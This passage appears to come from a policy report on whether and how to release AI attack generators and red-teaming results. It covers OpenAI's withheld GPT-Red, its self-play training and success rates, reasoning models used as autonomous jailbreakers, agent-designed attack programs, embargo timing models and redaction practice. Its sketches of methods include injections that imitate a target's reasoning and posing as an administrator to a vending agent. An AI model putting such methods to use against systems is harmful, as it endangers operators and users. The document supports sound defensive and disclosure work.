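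Unskilled attackers gain the most from a set of working attacks, because they can use it without the effort of running an attack generator. Developers can use the set to check earlier fixes, but not to find new weaknesses.

Fixed sets of attacks lose their value, however, as developers train their models against them. *garak* raises the concern that this may already have happened to the public conversations used to train its attacker, because many companies had used the same conversations to make their models safer. Publishing a fixed set can therefore make its attacks less useful to criminals.

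A set of published attacks stays useful to attackers if someone maintains it. Suppose a team publishes 100 working attacks, and half of any group of attacks stop working every three months. After a year, about 6 of the original attacks still work. If the team also adds 20 new working attacks each month, spread evenly over the month, about 87 attacks will work at the end of the year. Developers can block each new attack once they see it, but attackers always have some time to use it before then.

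None of the five tools is quite this kind of set, because their makers update them but don't promise that the stored attacks work on current products. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios to the original 111 and invited outsiders to contribute more. A Petri scenario is an instruction to the auditor rather than a finished attack, so its success still depends on the auditor and the target. Some techniques also stop working. For example, Petri's auditor can write the beginning of the target's reply, but this option is now off by default because many leading models no longer support it.

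When a probe in NVIDIA's garak succeeds, the tool saves the conversation on the user's computer, and the user can train the attacker model on these successes. Someone who scans many products can end up with a private set of working attacks and a better attacker than the one NVIDIA released. A security firm might report its findings, but a criminal would keep them private, and the public version would not improve.

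The British university team could make a reasonable case for publishing its search code if the code mostly combines known techniques and the developers have had time to respond. It could also publish a few of its 600 attack texts once retests show that the fixes work, so that other researchers can check the results. Maintaining a public set of working attacks would be much harder to justify, because the team would have to break the retailer's assistant again after every repair and publish the new attack.

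## Withholding a generator or releasing it in stages

OpenAI announced the attack generator GPT-Red on 15 July 2026 but kept it for its own use. A team that wants to be less restrictive can delay the release, give the generator only to people it has vetted, or run it for others without handing it over. The effect of each of these options depends on how soon somebody else could build something similar.

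### How GPT-Red learned to attack

OpenAI started with GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it through self-play, in which an attacker and a group of defenders improve by competing against each other. Wallace and colleagues built the contests from tasks OpenAI already used to train its models, such as searching the web, reading email and editing code.

For each contest, the training software chooses a task, a defender and a goal for the attacker, such as making the defender send private data to an outside address. It pauses the defender partway through the task and lets GPT-Red change something that a real outsider could reach, such as the text of an email. GPT-Red can test drafts on the defender and revise them based on its responses before submitting a final injection. If the injection fails automatic rule checks, GPT-Red gets no reward. Otherwise the defender continues its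 task with the injection in place. GPT-Red is rewarded if the attack succeeds, and the defender is rewarded if it resists the attack and completes its original task. A defender rewarded for resistance alone could learn to refuse everything. The software then updates both models.

In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When trained against a varied group of defenders, it learned to look for each defender's weaknesses. When an early version trained against nine defenders, the attacks it found against one didn't always work on the others. An outsider would therefore gain more from the attacker model than from a collection of its attacks.

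The training took about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest published safety run of its kind.

### What its success rates measure

The many success rates OpenAI has reported for GPT-Red measure quite different things. All are OpenAI's own results, which outsiders can't repeat without the model. The table combines figures from the paper and the announcement with one pair from MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*.

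| Result | Attack | Target | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84%, against 13% for humans | Indirect prompt injections | GPT-5.1 | Scenarios |
| 3 out of 3 | Injections developed in a simulation | A live vending-machine agent | Goals achieved |
| About 95%, then under 10% | One class of direct injection | GPT-5.1, then GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks of that class |
| Over 90%, then under 23% | Some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks | GPT-5, then GPT-5.6 | Selected attacks |
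| Under 4% | New indirect injections, in the same setting as the first row | GPT-5.6 | Attempts |
| 0.05% | Direct prompt injections | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts |

The first row comes from OpenAI's rerun of the 2025 prompt-injection competition. The scenarios were new to GPT-Red, but it may have already trained against GPT-5.1, because it trained against OpenAI's past models up to GPT-5.5.

Wallace and colleagues describe the human result of 13% as an average attack success rate. It is probably lower than what the participants achieved together, since in the original competition they beat even Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, in 35% of scenarios. The comparison therefore seems to be between a typical human attack and GPT-Red, which could practice on the target.

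GPT-5.5, with no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack without testing it. It did much better when it could query the target repeatedly, and GPT-Red did better still. Part of GPT-Red's lead over humans therefore comes from software that lets an attacker test attacks on the target, and other people can build such software.

The vending machine test was more realistic. Andon Labs, a company that studies how well AI agents do real jobs, had set up a machine in OpenAI's office run by an agent called Vendy, which talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulation in which to try attacks and see how the simulated agent responded. GPT-Red had to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, get Vendy to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another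 customer's order. After practicing in the simulation, it achieved all three goals on the live agent, in part by posing as a trusted administrator. OpenAI says it disclosed the weaknesses and that new safeguards are in testing.

So attacks can move from a simulation to a deployed product, but this simulation closely mirrored the real system, and most outside attackers would have to guess at parts of theirs. The test also covered only three goals. Even if those goals count as independent, three successes out of three are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 37%.

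In a third test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easier scenarios but then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red continued. GPT-Red's special training seems to matter most against difficult targets.

### How much safer GPT-5.6 became

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections, the new model failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 kept its general abilities and did not become more likely to refuse legitimate requests.

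The 84% for GPT-5.1 is a share of scenarios, while the figure of under 4% for GPT-5.6 is a share of attempts, so comparing them directly exaggerates the improvement. If every attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker with 50 attempts per scenario would succeed in about 87% of scenarios.

Measured robustness also depends on which attacks are used. GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 only 0.05% of the time overall, but a selection of the strongest attacks succeeded up to 23% of the time. Wallace and colleagues also excluded some strong attacks and whole types of task from GPT-5.6's training. In tests on these, the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, although scoring errors may explain some of the failures.

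GPT-5.6 was trained against GPT-Red's attacks, so its resistance to GPT-Red doesn't show how well it would resist an unfamiliar attacker. It also resisted every human attack from the 2025 competition, although the scoring wrongly counted one as a success. But people wrote those attacks for older models and couldn't adapt them to GPT-5.6. A new competition against GPT-5.6 would be a better test. However, OpenAI ran GPT-Red against the model without the safeguards of a finished product, so real attackers would face more obstacles than GPT-Red did.

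GPT-Red had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks than on prompt injections in text, so these results are weak evidence of how well it could get a model to give dangerous instructions. Wallace and colleagues add that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try. OpenAI sometimes gives it a human-written attack and asks for every variation.

### How hard it is to copy

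OpenAI said in its July announcement that it was withholding GPT-Red to keep the malicious abilities it had trained into the model away from attackers. It told MIT Technology Review that it was confident GPT-Red was stronger than any copy someone might make. Its researchers had worked on the model for more than a year with the resources of a very rich company. One of them, Chris Choquette-Choo, said training such an attacker was "not a trivial thing that someone could easily do".

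OpenAI's staff also have access that outsiders lack. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an earlier attacker that could read its target's full reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to users. This helped the attacker work out why an attempt had failed.

But at least one of GPT-Red's discoveries wasn't hard to match. An early version found an attack that imitates the target's own reasoning, so that the target treats a false conclusion as one it has already reached. OpenAI's researchers said they had not seen this attack before. After MIT Technology Review published its article, a team with no connection to OpenAI told the magazine it had come up with a very similar attack at around the same time.

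The outside team had been working on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released on 5 August 2025 alongside a red-teaming competition. The competition had a prize fund of $500,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Durner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* attributes the project to Charles Ye and a teammate. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago found related weaknesses in the same model.

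OpenAI replied that GPT-Red had discovered its version before the other team first mentioned theirs in a blog post, and OpenAI updated its paper to acknowledge the other work. The reply compares a discovery date with a publication date, so it doesn't settle who was first. The order hardly matters for a decision about release, because a very small team and a company with an enormous computing budget reached nearly the same attack at about the same time. GPT-Red's version worked on GPT-5.1 about 95% of the time.

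Still, the outside team had found one attack without building a tool to generate more. The episode is therefore good evidence that others can find GPT-Red's individual attacks, but much weaker evidence that they can copy GPT-Red. The competition had also paid many people to search the same model at once, which probably made rediscovery faster than usual.

### Cheaper ways to build an attacker

The basic method has been public since at least 2024, when *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* used reinforcement learning to generate indirect prompt injections. Its authors believed they were the first to automate this.

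An attacker may not need to train a model. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four ordinary reasoning models written instructions to jailbreak other models, then let them work without further guidance. Each attacking model held ten-turn conversations with nine target models, covering 70 harmful requests. Three AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 5, with 5 meaning detailed instructions that a layperson could follow.

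The study's headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests got a top-scoring answer from at least one of the 36 combinations of attacker and target. It is therefore a poor guide to how any single pair of models performed. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 got the top score from at least one target on 90% of the requests, but Qwen3 235B did so on only 12.86%, largely because it kept revealing its plans to the target. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring answer to 90% of the requests and Claude 4 Sonnet to 2.86%, or two requests.

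When Hagendorff and colleagues sent the same requests without an attacker, no target gave top-scoring answers to more than 4.28% of them. With attackers, the rate on DeepSeek-V3 rose from about 4% to 90%. Part of that increase may come from the number of tries, since the control used a single message and each attack had ten turns and four attackers, but repetition alone is unlikely to explain it.

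These models date from 2024 and 2025, and both attackers and targets have improved since. Even then, setting up such an attack took very little skill. Training can also make small models useful as attackers. According to *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey since updated, trained attackers with only a billion parameters have jailbroken much larger models.

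Agents can now improve the search methods too. In the *Claudini* experiments, Panfilov and colleagues had agents develop attack programs on three small models, using random strings of text as goals. They then tried the best programs on a 70-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained to resist prompt injection. The programs made it output a harmless test word in all 50 cases, while the best earlier method, after automatic tuning, succeeded in 82%. The two best agents, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, independently arrived at the same idea for a search method. *Claudini* suggests that this idea may be a local optimum, a solution that small changes don't improve. If several agents tend to arrive at the same idea, keeping one agent's program secret would protect very little.

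These programs still need the target's weights, and Hagendorff's attackers did badly against the most resistant target. Neither study shows that an outsider could build something as good as GPT-Red. Together with OpenAI's results for GPT-5.5, the two studies suggest that a moderately good attacker is easy to get, and that withholding GPT-Red mainly protects products that such an attacker can't break. That protection will probably shrink. OpenAI expects attackers of this kind to improve as the underlying models do, so someone who starts with a better model than GPT-5.5 may need much less training to match GPT-Red.

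### What withholding costs others

OpenAI has trained its latest model against GPT-Red, but other developers haven't had that chance. GPT-Red is therefore probably more dangerous to competitors' products than to OpenAI's. This is a good reason not to publish the weights, but it also means that competitors have the most to gain from testing their products with GPT-Red.

Withholding a generator also makes it harder for smaller companies to test their own systems. Customers who use GPT-5.6 benefit from its training, but a business still needs to know whether its own combination of model, instructions and tools is safe. Andon Labs found out because OpenAI chose to attack its vending machine. Most companies will have to use weaker public tools and, if those find nothing, may conclude that their systems are safer than they are.

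When researchers invent a defense that withstands ordinary attacks, it may still fail against GPT-Red, and nobody outside OpenAI can check.

OpenAI also has a commercial reason to withhold GPT-Red, since resistance to prompt injection helps sell AI agents and OpenAI would lose an advantage if others could use the tool. There is no sign that this decided the matter, and OpenAI's security argument is sensible by itself, but the company has a conflict of interest in deciding who gets access.

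OpenAI could avoid some of these drawbacks without a public release. It could run GPT-Red against other companies' models at their request, release an early version once current models resist it, or let a government institute repeat the main tests.

### Delaying the release

Delaying a generator's release gives developers time to fix the weaknesses it exploits before attackers get it. The delay helps only until someone else discovers the same method, so its value depends on how quickly that happens.

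Suppose others rediscover a method at a constant rate of λ per month. The chance that at least one of them does so during a delay of D months is

1 − e^(−λD).

At a rate of 0.1 per month, a three-month delay carries a 26% chance of rediscovery. For six months the chance is 45%, and for a year it is 70%. (The 27% in the embargo example came from a 10% chance each month, slightly more than this rate gives.)

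Long delays therefore give less protection than they appear to. At this rate, a three-month delay provides an average of 2.6 months before rediscovery or release, while a twelve-month delay provides only about seven.

This also gives a rough rule for when to stop waiting. Suppose each month of secrecy prevents harm worth b if nobody has rediscovered the method, and costs defenders c because they can't use the generator. After D months, the chance that the method is still secret is e^(−λD), so another month is worth it only while b × e^(−λD) is greater than c. The best delay is

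D = ln(b/c)/λ.

If the benefit of secrecy is twice the harm, the best delay is about seven months at a rate of 0.1 and less than two months at a rate of 0.4. If the benefit is smaller than the harm, the team shouldn't delay release.

The rediscovery rate, λ, is hard to estimate. Duplicate reports to bug-bounty programs could provide a starting point. If 30 of every 100 jailbreaks are reported a second time within three months, the rate is about 0.12 per month. Criminals don't file reports, so the true rate is higher. But many of the people who rediscover a jailbreak are honest, so only part of that rate reflects a danger. These figures are for single attacks, and a whole generator should take longer to rebuild.

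### Vetted and hosted access

With vetted access, the team gives the generator only to selected people, either permanently or until a wider release. One precedent is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave selected partners early access to it through a program called Project Glasswing. Mozilla reportedly used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before its public release, about ten times as many as with the previous model.

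Vetting works best when a few recipients can protect many people. Mozilla can repair Firefox for all its users, and the developer of a hosted model can repair the model for all its customers. A team could therefore protect many people by giving its generator to a few model developers. Vetting the thousands of companies that build products on those models would be much harder, and a single leak could undo the vetting, as happened with Cobalt Strike.

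A team can host the generator on its own servers instead of handing over the files. A customer proves that it owns a target, the generator attacks that target, and the customer receives a report. The host can keep logs, limit the number of attacks and cut off anyone who misuses the service.

GPT-Red's vending-machine test points to a weakness in this arrangement. A criminal could build a copy of someone else's shopping assistant, submit it as their own product, and then use the resulting attacks on the real assistant. Proof that the customer owns the copy wouldn't prevent this. The host would have to check what the target imitates. Unless the customer proved that it ran the live product, the host could return only a description of each weakness and one harmless example. The host should also watch for customers who collect large numbers of attacks, which they could use to train their own attacker.

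Honest customers also have concerns, because a developer that submits an unreleased model to a competitor's attack service reveals the model's weaknesses to that competitor. A nonprofit or government institute would be a more acceptable host than OpenAI, but OpenAI would still have to trust it with GPT-Red.

### Mozilla's free and paid probes

Mozilla combines these approaches. Its AI security team, 0DIN, has published a scanner built on NVIDIA's garak. Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* lists 179 community probes in the open version, plus six from 0DIN's bug bounty. Customers who pay for the managed version also get nearly 500 "pre-disclosure" probes from the bounty program, which test for techniques that aren't yet public. 0DIN says it will add probes to the open version as it discloses more of what researchers find.

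The arrangement has advantages. Customers who pay for early warning help fund the bounties. Everyone else gets a working scanner, and 0DIN can hold back an attack while the affected developers work on a fix. Mozilla argues that keeping all its tools private would make 0DIN "marginally stronger while leaving the broader internet weaker".

However, 0DIN earns money from undisclosed probes, which lose their value as advance notice once they become public, so it has a reason to disclose them slowly. A company that can't afford the managed version may remain exposed to an attack that paying customers already know how to look for. This doesn't show that Mozilla delays disclosure for profit, but customers and researchers can't easily tell whether it does.

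Outsiders could tell more if Mozilla published how many new probes its 0DIN program adds each month. If the number of undisclosed probes is steady, it equals the monthly intake multiplied by the average time before disclosure. A stock of 500 could mean that 0DIN adds about 167 a month and holds each for three months, or adds about 42 a month and holds each for a year. A three-month hold would be an ordinary embargo, while a one-year hold would look more like a subscription business that depends on secrecy. A fixed deadline for every probe, with public reasons for any exception, would remove most of the doubt.

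Paid access also spreads the attacks beyond the paying customers. Every scan sends the probes to a target, which may run on another company's model and store its logs with a third company. A customer who scans a supplier's chatbot may therefore give undisclosed attacks to several companies that never signed 0DIN's terms.

### A model of release timing

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), listed as a paper for the GameSec conference in October 2026, attempts to calculate how long defenders should have a dangerous tool to themselves. It concerns AI models that can find, exploit and repair software flaws, but part of its reasoning also applies to attack generators aimed at AI systems.

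In the game, a defender and an attacker race to find the same software flaws. Before the race starts, an AI lab chooses whether to release a new model to both at once, give it to the defender W weeks early, or withhold it from both throughout the 48-week game.

The attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. The attacker can also find the flaw by studying a released patch. Each week, each player attempts one step, and the chance of success depends on the model that player has.

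Lacking direct measurements of these probabilities, Landolt and colleagues asked five AI "experts", all versions of GPT-5.1 with different professional roles, to estimate them from test results. For Mythos Preview, the average estimates were 31% a week for finding a flaw, 26% for writing an exploit, 31% for writing a patch and 37% for testing it. For the older Claude Opus 4.6, they were 22% for finding a flaw and 14% for writing an exploit.

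A step that succeeds with probability p each week takes 1/p weeks on average. If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker needs about 7.1 weeks to get a working exploit, while the defender needs about 10.2 weeks to ship a patch. If the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the exploit takes about 11.7 weeks. Early access thus changes the defender's position from three weeks behind to a week and a half ahead, before users begin installing the patch. (These averages are for a single flaw and leave out the players' strategies.)

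The full game gives a similar result. Between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, giving each new model to both sides raised attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34 and barely changed the defender's losses. The defender benefited from having a better model than the attacker.

The lab chooses W to maximize

U(W) = u(W) − cW,

where u(W) is the defender's welfare and c is the lab's cost of withholding the model for another week. For Mythos Preview, the best choice was 24 weeks, or about 168 days, which cut the attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27 compared with immediate public release. When Landolt and colleagues varied the estimated probabilities, early access for defenders was the best choice in 80% to 95% of simulations, depending on which new model the lab was releasing.

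The figure of 168 days is much less reliable than the general preference for early access. With one software flaw in the game instead of two, the best window falls to 84 days. The penalty for delay is also an assumption. Landolt and colleagues tried a range of values and picked one for which an intermediate window is best. They describe their result as a strategy rather than a precise duration.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker stays one generation behind until the window closes because nobody leaks the new model or builds an equivalent. At a rediscovery rate of 0.1 per month, an equivalent would have a 42% chance of appearing within 168 days, so the best window would probably be shorter.

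Repairs also reach users differently in the case of attack generators. Users of a hosted model get a repair immediately instead of after nine weeks, which again favors a shorter window, but copies of an open-weight model may never get it.

The game has only one defender, but GPT-Red could help many. OpenAI has in effect given itself early access with no end date, while other developers, like attackers, have no access. To give defenders in general the head start recommended in the analysis of the game, OpenAI would have to let other developers use GPT-Red, or run it against their products for them, before attackers have anything comparable.

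## Deciding what a paper prints

A team that keeps its attack generator private may still want to publish a paper about it. Other researchers need details to check the work, but some of those details would also help an attacker. The team can decide about each part separately. It might print one part, show another only to reviewers and the affected developers, and hold back a third until the developers have fixed a weakness.

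Four papers from 2026 show how much these choices vary. In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman trained a small model to talk AI agents into misusing their tools, for example to send out private data. In *MOBILECYBENCH*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues had AI agents look for flaws in 13 Android apps, so their targets were ordinary software rather than AI models. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers describe the Dreadnode agent that made 674 attacks on Llama Scout. In *AJAR*, Dou and Yang built software that lets an AI agent run published jailbreak methods and erase failed attempts from the conversation.

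| Paper | Releases or plans to release | Withholds | Contact with affected developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nellessen and Kachman | Code, the trained attacker, transcripts of attacks on open-weight models | Successful attack texts against commercial services | Planned before the release |
| Zhang and colleagues | Test software, app environments, 495 automated checks, 5 flaws that were already public | Exploits, run logs, the other flaws until fixes ship | Reported all 23 new flaws |
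| Dheekonda and colleagues | Software, test goals, eight harmful outputs word for word | Four of the eight attack prompts, "for brevity" | None before publication |
| Dou and Yang | Code and data | Nothing mentioned | None mentioned |

### The claim and the success rates

Readers can check a claim only if they know the target's exact version, the number of attempts and what counted as a success. An attacker learns little more from these details than that a weakness exists and roughly where to look.

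Readers can learn a lot from the harmless numbers in Dreadnode's paper. Its headline success rate is about 85%, but its results table divides the 674 attacks into 401 full jailbreaks, 20 partial ones and 253 refusals. By that count, only 59.5% fully succeeded. The 85% instead matches the 573 "findings" as a share of all attacks. Of these findings, 421 have a severity rating of medium or higher, the same as the number of full and partial jailbreaks combined. The other 152 have a low rating and seem to be responses that the table counts as refusals. A spreadsheet listing each attack's label and score, without its text, would settle this question, which the harmful outputs in the appendix leave open.

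Success rates for named products are riskier to print because they show attackers where to start, and they can mislead readers if the controls are missing. In their abstract, Nellessen and Kachman report success in 56.0% of attempts on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In their full results, the same attacker succeeded 40.7% of the time before training, so training added about 15 percentage points. Against OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano, training reduced the success rate from 2.4% to 0.3%.

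The attacker's success rate improved much more on the model it had trained against, from 1.7% to 67.0%. The starting rate was low partly because the researchers had chosen test tasks on which an untrained attacker succeeded at most 6% of the time. Readers need to know how researchers selected their tasks, and attackers gain almost nothing from knowing this.

Replacing product names with letters gives little protection once other people have the attack. If the attack succeeds 56% of the time on one product and 0.3% of the time on another, someone who tries five random tasks on each has a 98% chance of at least one success on the first and a 1.5% chance on the second. Meanwhile, customers wouldn't know which product had the problem, and other researchers couldn't repeat the test. It makes more sense to withhold the names only until the developers have had time to respond.

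### The method and the code

To judge a method, readers need to know what access the attacker had, how it revised its attempts, when it stopped and how the judge worked. They also need the exact model names. Dheekonda and colleagues list Kimi K2 Instruct as both attacker and judge, while Help Net Security says the study used Kimi 2.5. Someone repeating the experiment with the wrong version might get quite different results.

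Researchers still publish attack methods that work on real products, even though a capable language model may be able to rebuild an attack from a good explanation. For example, the UK AI Security Institute published an automated attack on commercial safeguards in February 2026.

Better software can make public attack techniques more effective, which weakens the common defense that a paper's techniques were already public. Dou and Yang say in their ethics statement that they focused on "publicly discussed attack families", but their own results show that their software, AJAR, adds to what was public. On 200 harmful requests, one published method succeeded 65.0% of the time in its original form and 76.0% of the time in AJAR. Of the 47 requests on which only AJAR succeeded, 36 involved erasing part of the conversation first. The target was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, so the improvement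 on current products may be smaller.

Dheekonda made a similar argument to Help Net Security, saying that the techniques were public and that the real change was in access and scale. He also acknowledged that work that once required scripting skills now takes less effort, which seems a fairer description of the risk.

Researchers deciding what to release can consider the code that attacks separately from the code that measures. Zhang and colleagues released their measuring code, a set of automated checks that they call "probes", although the checks attack nothing. After an agent has tried an exploit, a check looks for signs that the app broke one of its own security rules, such as a changed location record in a home-automation app. Other researchers can inspect these checks and run new agents against them without seeing any of the original exploits. Zhang and colleagues also report that they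 edited five checks after those checks had detected successful exploits, and that none of the edits made a check easier to trigger. Readers can test this claim by examining the checks.

Withholding the exploits makes the results harder to verify. Zhang and colleagues attribute the agents' successes to 19 distinct flaws, but outsiders can't fully check this until the remaining flaws become public. They also can't check in the logs that one of the Claude agents refused to continue in 42.4% of its runs.

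The protection is probably brief as well. The best agent broke a security rule in 7 of the 13 apps when it attacked from the victim's phone. It had only the app that any user can download, and two attempts per app of up to two hours each. All five agents found the same 4 flaws. A criminal with a similar agent could therefore rediscover some of the withheld exploits in an afternoon, although the agent might refuse to help. Withholding them mainly stops people who can't run such an agent, but that is still worthwhile while the apps' maintainers prepare fixes.

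### Attack texts

Readers need to see a few attack texts to understand what the researchers did. They may need the full set to repeat the measurement exactly, but the team can give that to reviewers and the affected developers.

Nellessen and Kachman plan to withhold the attack messages that worked on commercial services, to prevent immediate exploitation, but they plan to release the trained model that wrote them. The version they tried on Gemini needed only one message per attempt and had never been trained against Gemini. Unless Google has since improved Gemini, anyone with the model could use it to write new messages and expect about half of them to work on similar tasks.

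Withholding the trained attacker as well would help only a little if the training code were public. Training took 156 hours on an A100, a powerful graphics processor, which would cost $312 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The planned redaction therefore stops only people who can't run the released code. A team that withholds one item should check whether another item in the release can produce it.

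A team can also withhold its attack texts and prove later that it didn't change them. It puts the texts in one file and prints the file's hash, a short code calculated from the contents. If the team later releases the file, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the file is the same. A hash doesn't show that the attacks worked, so reviewers still have to test some of them.

### Harmful outputs and logs

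Dreadnode's appendix prints eight harmful answers on subjects including malware, drugs and self-harm, but omits the attack prompts for four of them. A developer trying to repair the model would need those prompts more than the answers, which anyone could use.

Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the work was meant for awareness and research demonstration, and confirmed he had not coordinated disclosure with Meta beforehand. Warning Meta would have done less good than warning the developer of a closed model, but Meta could have used the information to improve later versions. The researchers had also accessed the model through Groq, a company that runs open-weight models for customers, and Groq could have considered adding a filter.

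A reasonable argument for printing outputs is that automated judges make mistakes and readers may want to see what a top score means. For example, the appendix presents one of the eight answers as production-grade attack software, but the printed answer is a short piece of code followed by a paragraph claiming that the program is complete. Without the text, a reader would have to accept the judge's score.

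But eight answers chosen for their impact can't show how often the judge was wrong. The team could instead ask two independent experts to rate a random sample of 100 apparent jailbreaks. If they confirmed 90, the true share of real jailbreaks would probably be between 83% and 94%. Readers would learn more about the judge's accuracy from that result than from shocking examples, and the team wouldn't have to publish a harmful answer.

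Researchers can avoid much of the problem by choosing attack goals carefully. In Nellessen and Kachman's experiments, an attack succeeded if the agent carried out a forbidden action in a simulated bank, office or similar environment, and software could check this automatically. The logs contain invented data rather than instructions for real crimes. The researchers still have to worry about the attack texts but have far less harmful output to redact.

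### What conferences require

Scientific conferences want researchers to share enough for others to check their results, but also to avoid harm. These aims can conflict when the result is a working attack. The rules of USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference that accepts papers on jailbreaks and prompt injection, are one way of handling this conflict.

For the 2027 conference, USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) requires each paper to have an "Open Science" appendix listing the code, data and other materials needed to evaluate it. It accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason to keep material private. Authors should then say what will stay private and, if they can, share it with the reviewers assigned to the paper. Only those reviewers may see it. Authors who can't share it even with them must explain why.

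This arrangement is better than making authors choose between full publication and secrecy. A reviewer can run the private code and check whether it reproduces the reported success rates. But later readers have to trust that a reviewer did this, and a busy one may have only looked at the appendix.

In its slightly different rules for 2026, USENIX gave authors an exception if publishing an attack method would let people misuse it before defenses were in place. This suggests that the secrecy should eventually end, whereas "adversarial risk" has no such end date. The instructions for sharing materials also mentioned unpatched exploits as something authors might withhold, but expected them to publish everything else. The organizers would reject an accepted paper if its authors withheld materials without a satisfactory reason.

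In 2026, USENIX required a separate ethics appendix, and authors had to analyze how their work affected each group of people involved. For 2027, it strongly encourages the appendix but doesn't require it. Reviewers still assess the ethics of every paper and can reject one on ethical grounds. USENIX expects most papers that use established methods to need little analysis, which leaves more time for unusual risks.

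In *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues examined 99 calls for papers from four leading security conferences and interviewed 20 researchers. When USENIX Security made ethics sections mandatory in 2025, it rejected over 20% of papers in the first round, mainly because the sections were missing. Some interviewees feared that stricter rules would lead people to have a chatbot write the ethics section. Interviewees also complained that rules differed between conferences and changed every year, so a team should read the current rules of its chosen conference, especially if it has submitted elsewhere before.

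Hantke and colleagues also searched papers from 2000 to 2024 for discussions of ethics. Such a search can't show how many jailbreak researchers warned developers before publishing. Dreadnode's paper includes a content warning but no statement that the researchers hadn't contacted Meta. Readers learned that from a journalist. A required sentence stating whom the researchers contacted and when would be easy to check and would leave little room for vague language.

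Even careful reviewers may disagree about what to publish. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) presents a hypothetical case in which researchers find a weakness in a wireless medical implant whose manufacturer has gone out of business. Waiting for the manufacturer to fix it is pointless, and according to the paper, there may be no universally accepted decision in such cases. Weaknesses in old open-weight models that nobody maintains can raise a similar problem.

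The conference schedule also affects how long a developer has to fix a weakness before the paper appears. The first deadline for the 2027 conference was 25 August 2026, with decisions due on 3 December. If a team submitted its paper and reported a weakness that day, proposing publication after 90 days, that period would end on 23 November, before the decision. USENIX plans to put papers from this round online after final versions are due on 14 January 2027, but authors can request an embargo until the conference opens on 11 August, which gives a slow developer almost seven more months.

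Authors may post a paper online while reviewers are still reading it. The conference can still improve the final version, but attackers may already have the first one.

### The dispute over demonstration code

Researchers who find a software flaw often write proof-of-concept code, a small program that demonstrates the flaw. Security experts have argued for decades about whether to publish such code, and much of that argument also applies to attack texts.

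In *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*, an SC Media commentary, Douglas McKee of the security company Rapid7 argues that skilled attackers will write their own code if a flaw is valuable enough, so secrecy leaves them with an advantage. Defenders who have the code can test whether their detection systems work, and can give it to an AI model, which McKee says can produce detection rules within seconds.

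McKee's own opening example is one of the best arguments against publication. In December 2025, attackers used public demonstration code for React2Shell, a serious flaw in widely used web software, to target more than 50 organizations within hours. A detection rule that takes seconds to write can still take days to reach every company that needs it. McKee accepts that public code helps unskilled attackers, and calls for a middle ground between secrecy and reckless disclosure.

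The example doesn't show how many of these attacks would have happened anyway, since skilled groups might have written their own code that week. But McKee's argument is about skilled attackers, and it barely applies to people who can adapt code but couldn't have written it. Shevlane and Dafoe expected this group to gain most.

For AI systems, the case for printing an attack depends largely on how many separate defenders need its text. Imagine 1,000 companies whose shopping agents have the same prompt-injection weakness, and each company runs its own filter. If publishing an example raises the share with a working filter from 5% to 60%, the number of exposed companies falls from 950 to 400. By the same reasoning as for releasing a tool, the risk to each exposed company could more than double before publication did more harm than good. This assumes that the companies update their filters before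 the attacks begin, which seems optimistic given the React2Shell attacks.

McKee's argument is much weaker for jailbreaks of a hosted model, because one developer can block them for everyone after a private report. Publishing the text of a jailbreak would give little extra protection, and anyone could try it until the developer blocked it.

Demonstrating a prompt injection with a harmless goal, such as revealing a code word, doesn't make it safe to publish, because an attacker can often replace that goal with a harmful one.

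### Redacting an invented paper

The British university team found three weaknesses in the retailer's shopping assistant. By the agreed publication date, the developers have fixed two, hidden instructions in product reviews and requests in Welsh. Long conversations still weaken the model's refusals, and its supplier has asked for another 60 days. The team agrees and prepares a redacted paper.

| Part | Draft | Printed version |
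|---|---|---|
| Claim | Describes all three weaknesses | Describes the two fixed ones and says that a third remains open |
| Success rates | All three, before and after the fixes | The same figures, with the third labeled only "weakness C" |
| Method | Full account of the search | Access, number of attempts, cost and judge, but not how the search found weakness C |
| Code | Attack generator and measuring code | Measuring code and the part of the generator that combines public techniques |
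| Attack texts | All 600 | Three for the hidden instructions, two in Welsh, and a hash of the full file |
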